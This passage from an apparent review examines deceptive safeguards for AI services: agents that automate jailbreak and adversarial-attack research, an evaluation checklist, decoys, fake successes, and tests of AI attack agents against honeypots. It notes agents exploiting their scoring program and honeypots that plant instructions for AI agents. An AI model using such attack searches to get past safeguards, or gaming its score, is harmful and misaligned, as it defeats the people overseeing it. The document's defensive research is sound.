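Designing an attack for each defense takes expert time, and AI agents can now do part of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break published defenses for image classifiers. The best combination of agents broke 87% of defenses rewritten as teaching exercises but only 37% of those in original research code.

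In an earlier version of the benchmark, one agent had to attack 51 research implementations in four successive stages. It ran the defense correctly on 31, obtained a gradient on 22, took a single attack step on 13, and ran an attack with many steps on 11. When a defense had obfuscated gradients that did not lead toward an adversarial example, the agent never found a fix. These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the limits of current agents.

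By 2026, agents were also improving the attack algorithms themselves. *Claudini* argues that every new defense should, at a minimum, withstand this kind of automated research. Two independent runs against the same safety classifier produced quite different algorithms, with success rates of 75% and 80%, so a tester should run the process more than once. The agents did much better when they started from a library of existing attacks. One agent's lowest loss on a practice task was 0.12 with the full library, compared with 2.12 with only GCG and internet access.

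In the same year, *APEX* used GPT-5.4 to write attacks tailored to each defense it tested, with feedback from previous attempts. This takes much less human effort than designing every attack by hand.

Automating the attack search does not correct a misleading signal. The agents in *Claudini* worked to lower the loss for a chosen output, the same kind of loss that TrapSuffix distorts. Given only that score, an agent might become very good at finding decoys. Its reward should come from independently checked answers to requests that it did not use during development. Separate requests matter because results on the development request may not carry over to new ones. In *Claudini*, the strongest published method reached a loss of 0.02 on the single request used to develop attacks but 0.91 on new ones, while the agents' best method reached 0.13 and 0.23.

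The tester also has to check that an agent has attacked the safeguard and not the scoring program. *Claudini* allowed people to intervene if an agent began to exploit its score. An agent's failure to find an attack is useful evidence if the same agent has broken weakened versions of the defense, but another attacker could still find one.

### One-page checklist

Carlini and colleagues warn against following any such list without thinking about the particular defense, because a useless defense could satisfy every item.

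1. State whether the claim is that no attack exists, that attacks cost more, or that attacks are traceable.
2. Define the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget. Assume that the attacker knows how the safeguard works.
3. Choose the requests and the number of trials in advance. Plan for about 300 independent trials to support a claim of under 1%.
4. Tell testers about decoys and fakes. Provide a switch or comparison models, and a private log of every fake.
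5. List the signals that the safeguard corrupts. Run at least one search that depends on none of them.
6. Try attacks from an undefended copy, several different kinds of search, and skilled people.
7. Check the attack for missing gradients, unstable scores, discarded successes and unfinished searches.
8. Confirm that the attack succeeds on the undefended model and on deliberately weakened versions of the defense.
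9. Compare fakes with plain refusals, or decoys with ordinary refusal training. Adapt the attack to each version.
10. Continue after every apparent success. Plot real jailbreaks against queries and against answers checked, well past the point where the curves level off.
11. Score all answers with a judge that neither the defender nor the attack used.
12. Have people check random samples of accepted and rejected answers without knowing their source. Measure precision and recall with the safeguard switched on.
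13. Report raw harm, traced harm and attacker-claimed success separately, with confidence intervals.
14. Report false alarms and the effect on ordinary users.
15. Publish the attack settings and, where it is safe, the code. Repeat the test whenever the model, detector or fakes change.

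## When deceiving attackers is worth doing anyway

A company could still want a deceptive safeguard as one layer among several, even if an adaptive evaluation shows that a determined attacker can get past it. Many attackers run standard tools unchanged, and an attack that takes longer gives the company more time to notice it. Li and colleagues argue that the records HoneyTrap keeps of an attack can also help improve the defense.

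### Secrets that a defender can replace

The traditional objection to deceiving attackers comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in an 1883 article on military cryptography that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can replace a stolen key in a day, but replacing the whole system takes much longer. By this principle, a safeguard that works only while attackers are unaware of it is badly designed.

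Defenders can reply that a hosted service has something like a key, because the company can change its detector and the style of its fakes whenever it likes. An attacker who has learned to recognize last month's fakes may then have to start again. The company can also limit how many queries an account sends and ban accounts that look hostile.

The comparison with a key is imperfect because an attacker learns almost nothing about a good cipher key from a failed guess, but gets another example of what fakes look like from every fake. The company therefore has to change the fakes faster than attackers learn to recognize them.

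None of this works for released weights. The developer can't recall them, monitor their use or ban anyone, and attackers can run as many searches as their hardware allows. Someone who downloads a model can run it without add-ons such as ProAct and CMPE. Decoys trained into the weights remain in downloaded copies, but the developer can't replace them there. Attackers can also use public weights to prepare prompts for a hosted version of the same model.

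### What delay is worth

Suppose that each query has a chance $s$ of producing a real jailbreak and an independent chance $d$ of getting the account banned. The attacker succeeds before the ban, or on the same query, with probability

$$\frac{s}{1-(1-s)(1-d)}$$

The table uses an invented value of 1% for $d$.

| Chance of success per query | Average queries needed without bans | Success with one account | Success with five accounts |
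|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 84% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 33% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% | 38% |

Making the attack ten times slower cuts its success rate from 84% to 33%, even if the company's monitoring does not improve. But an attacker with five accounts can regain most of the lost success rate, so the value of delay depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

Fake successes don't necessarily cause this kind of delay. An attacker who believes a fake stops early and sends fewer queries, as PAIR did against CMPE. If the attacker doubts the answers, they have to check more of them, but they can do so offline, where the company can't see it. This checking takes time but adds no queries. If each check takes ten minutes, 15 checks take two and a half hours, which helps only a company that reviews suspicious accounts that quickly.

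A company with a good detector could more simply ban accounts that the detector flags repeatedly. Suppose the detector misses 5% of attacks and every miss gives the attacker a harmful answer. Someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company bans the account at the third flag, the chance falls to 14%, whether the flagged requests got refusals or fakes. Fakes could still help by keeping attackers on an account that the company is watching, when a refusal might have led them to open another. The experiments on ProAct, HoneyTrap and CMPE did not measure this.

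Bans also affect innocent people. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests at random, about 8% of users who send 100 requests will collect three flags. Network defenders reduce this problem with decoys that legitimate users have no reason to touch, such as a fake server or a fake password, so any contact is a strong sign of an attack.

### Decoys tested on human experts

The best controlled evidence comes from *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021). The paper analyzes an experiment in which professional red teamers each spent a day attacking a private copy of a simulated company network. The main analysis included 123 of the 139 participants.

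The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. The network had 50 real computers, and for two of the groups it also had 50 decoys. The decoys looked like real computers in a scan but did not respond to anything else, so every attack on them failed. Some participants got a one-sentence warning that there might be deception on the network.

The table gives averages per participant. EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows, and the researchers had deliberately left some computers vulnerable to it. They counted these attacks by running the recorded traffic through intrusion-detection software.

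| Group | Participants | Successful exploits reported | EternalBlue alerts on real computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Participants who faced decoys reported significantly fewer successes, and those who had also been warned made the least progress on several measures. The warning had no statistically significant effect on its own. The decoys also worked well as an alarm, because every participant who faced them set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real computer.

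Warned participants touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 for those without a warning. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that the warned participants went looking for the deception. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real computers for fakes, writing that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

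This result fits Kerckhoffs's principle better than critics of deception might expect. The warned participants knew the method but not which computers were decoys, and the defense still worked. However, the warning was vague, and a description of how the decoys behaved might have helped them much more.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers compared the groups on many measures and left out most results that were not significant, so some of the reported differences could be chance. Thirteen participants without decoys stole valuable files, compared with six who faced decoys. The discussion section calls this difference significant, but its p-value was 0.055. The participants also had only a day and faced no consequences if a decoy exposed them, which may have made them less careful than real attackers.

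*The Moonraker Study* (2020) is a smaller piece of support from the same field. It found that deception on the attacked computers stopped participants from completing a data-theft task and left them more confused.

Neither experiment is direct evidence that fake successes work. In the experiment with 123 red teamers, attacks on decoys visibly failed, and participants who had not been warned often kept retrying them. ProAct and CMPE, by contrast, are designed to convince attackers that they have already succeeded. The network decoys also doubled the number of apparent targets, so they would have wasted attackers' effort even if nobody had formed a belief about them.

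### Do AI agents fall for decoys?

AI agents now carry out attacks too, and they may be easier to deceive than people. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky designed decoys around the weaknesses of language models, such as limited memory and a tendency to get stuck in loops. The security company Horizon3 compared 21 models with 47 human red teamers and reported in its *Proactive Security Virtual Summit* that the models fell for deception 78.5% of the time and the people 37%. Even when models identified a trap in their reasoning, they attacked it about 73% of the time. These figures come from a vendor's summary of its own research, which used questionnaires instead of live attacks.

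Decoys work less well when the attacker is prepared for them. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave the same AI attack agent two prompts. With an ordinary prompt, it correctly identified 19% of honeypots, which are fake systems set up to attract attackers. With a prompt that listed known signs of honeypots and explained how to interpret them, it identified 97% and wrongly flagged the real service only 0.7% of the time. The agent had collected nearly the same evidence in both cases, so the improvement came from how it interpreted that evidence.

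The honeypots were widely used open-source programs with published weaknesses, and a new decoy might be harder to recognize. The experiment still shows that a decoy can quickly lose its value once the signs that identify it are public, because the attacker needed only a longer prompt. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes a similar problem with honeypots that plant hidden instructions for AI agents, since developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions.

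Two experiments from November 2026 help separate the effect of decoys from that of ordinary security. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a small web service that leaked a real access key, then told an AI agent to export the service's records. The agent ran on a small 4-billion-parameter model and had 20 sessions against each version of the service.

| Version | Records exported | Agent cut off |
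|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced by a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented every theft, so the fake key could not prevent any more. It did identify the attacker, and the service then blocked that client for 15 minutes. Blocking the attacker could also prevent later thefts where ordinary security is imperfect, but this experiment had no second weakness for the agent to find.

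The position of the decoys mattered too. In an earlier test, a different model ignored every decoy because the real key was also available, and it exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi concludes that a decoy has to lie on the attacker's path.

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) diverted suspected attackers to an isolated copy of the application with fake secrets. Once a client touched a decoy or sent a suspicious request to a part of the application that the defenders thought vulnerable, a router sent all its later requests to the copy. They tested this on 40 web applications with known vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of the real applications without the defense and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions, compromised 20 without the defense and none with it, though only 31 of its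 40 runs with the defense were valid.

ARTEX's attacks often still worked, but they hit the copy, which it broke into in 14 of the 31 valid runs. Across all the tests with ARTEX, it reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and in five of those reports it had labeled something else a decoy.

This arrangement depends less on fooling the attacker than a fake answer does, because an attacker who recognizes the copy still can't reach the real application from the same account. But Roh and colleagues did not compare it with blocking the same clients, which might have protected the applications equally well. They also gave the router a fixed way to identify each attacker. A real attacker could return under a new identity and avoid the requests that had triggered the move.

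### What a wrong flag costs

Even with an accurate detector, most people who receive a fake answer could be legitimate users. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 95% of attacks but also flags 1% of legitimate requests. Out of a million requests, it flags 950 attacks and 9,990 legitimate requests, so 91% of the fake answers go to legitimate users. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, about half of the fake answers would still go to legitimate users.

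As Soosahabi and Namsani point out, blocking affects the same people as deception, because both depend on the same detector. But someone who gets a refusal knows that the service did not help and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. A nurse who asks about a dangerous drug interaction and gets a plausible but false answer may believe it. Fake answers made of meaningless code are less likely to cause this kind of harm, but they leave the user confused about what went wrong.

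The CMPE experiments can't show how serious this is, because Soosahabi and Namsani "did not conduct a dedicated study of the collateral effects" on benign users. They add that these users may still need clear refusals, and suggest that misdirection may be better suited to systems where software agents deal with each other and no person is directly misled.

Deception can also harm legitimate software agents. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent already had the correct access key but used a planted one it found, and the service cut it off. A person who relies on such an agent may receive a fabricated answer through it and be even less likely to notice. In 117 runs by Roh and colleagues, a program that followed links like an ordinary visitor was never moved to the copy. But the program did not log in, search or upload anything, and the router could not return a user it had moved by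 mistake.

### Honesty rules

Deception can also conflict with the rules that developers set for their models. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude should "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with." The rule has no exception for suspected attackers. Anthropic also asks Claude to be open when it declines a task, not to give a deliberately weaker answer while pretending otherwise, and to tell users what it can't help with so that they can seek help elsewhere. Claude would break all of these rules if it wrote a misdirection response itself.

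A company could have a separate program write the fakes, as ProAct and CMPE do, so that the main model never deceives anyone. This may satisfy the wording of a rule about the model's conduct, but users see a single service and can't tell which part of it wrote an answer. Training the main model to deceive is riskier. Soosahabi and Namsani warn that teaching a large general-purpose model when to misdirect could lead to unintended false or confusing answers, so they prefer a small separate model.

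The company could also announce that it may send false answers to suspected attackers. The experiment with red teamers suggests that a general warning need not weaken a decoy and may even strengthen it. But honest users would read the announcement too, and someone with a sensitive medical question might begin to doubt a correct answer, just as the warned participant began to suspect real computers.

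### Where deception could earn its place

These drawbacks are a reason to refuse a request after one uncertain flag and save deception for accounts with much stronger evidence against them. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests at random, only about one user in 9,000 would get at least three flags in ten requests, while an attacker whose requests it flags 95% of the time almost always would. Real false alarms are less random, since a toxicologist or security researcher may ask ten suspicious-looking questions in a row. The company would still need human review and a quick way to restore an account.

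Bait that ordinary users never encounter gives stronger evidence of an attack than a detector's classification of a user's questions. Trap tokens could be such bait if they are rare enough in normal text. Another example is a fake access key inside a company's own systems, which deceives only someone who tries to use it. With either kind of bait, the company can respond to an alarm by blocking the account, so it doesn't need to make up an answer to a user's question.

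Fabricated answers are easiest to justify on a hosted service, for requests where a real answer could do grave harm and a false one could not. Even then, the company should first find out whether fabricated answers protect better than refusals combined with bans, which deceive nobody.
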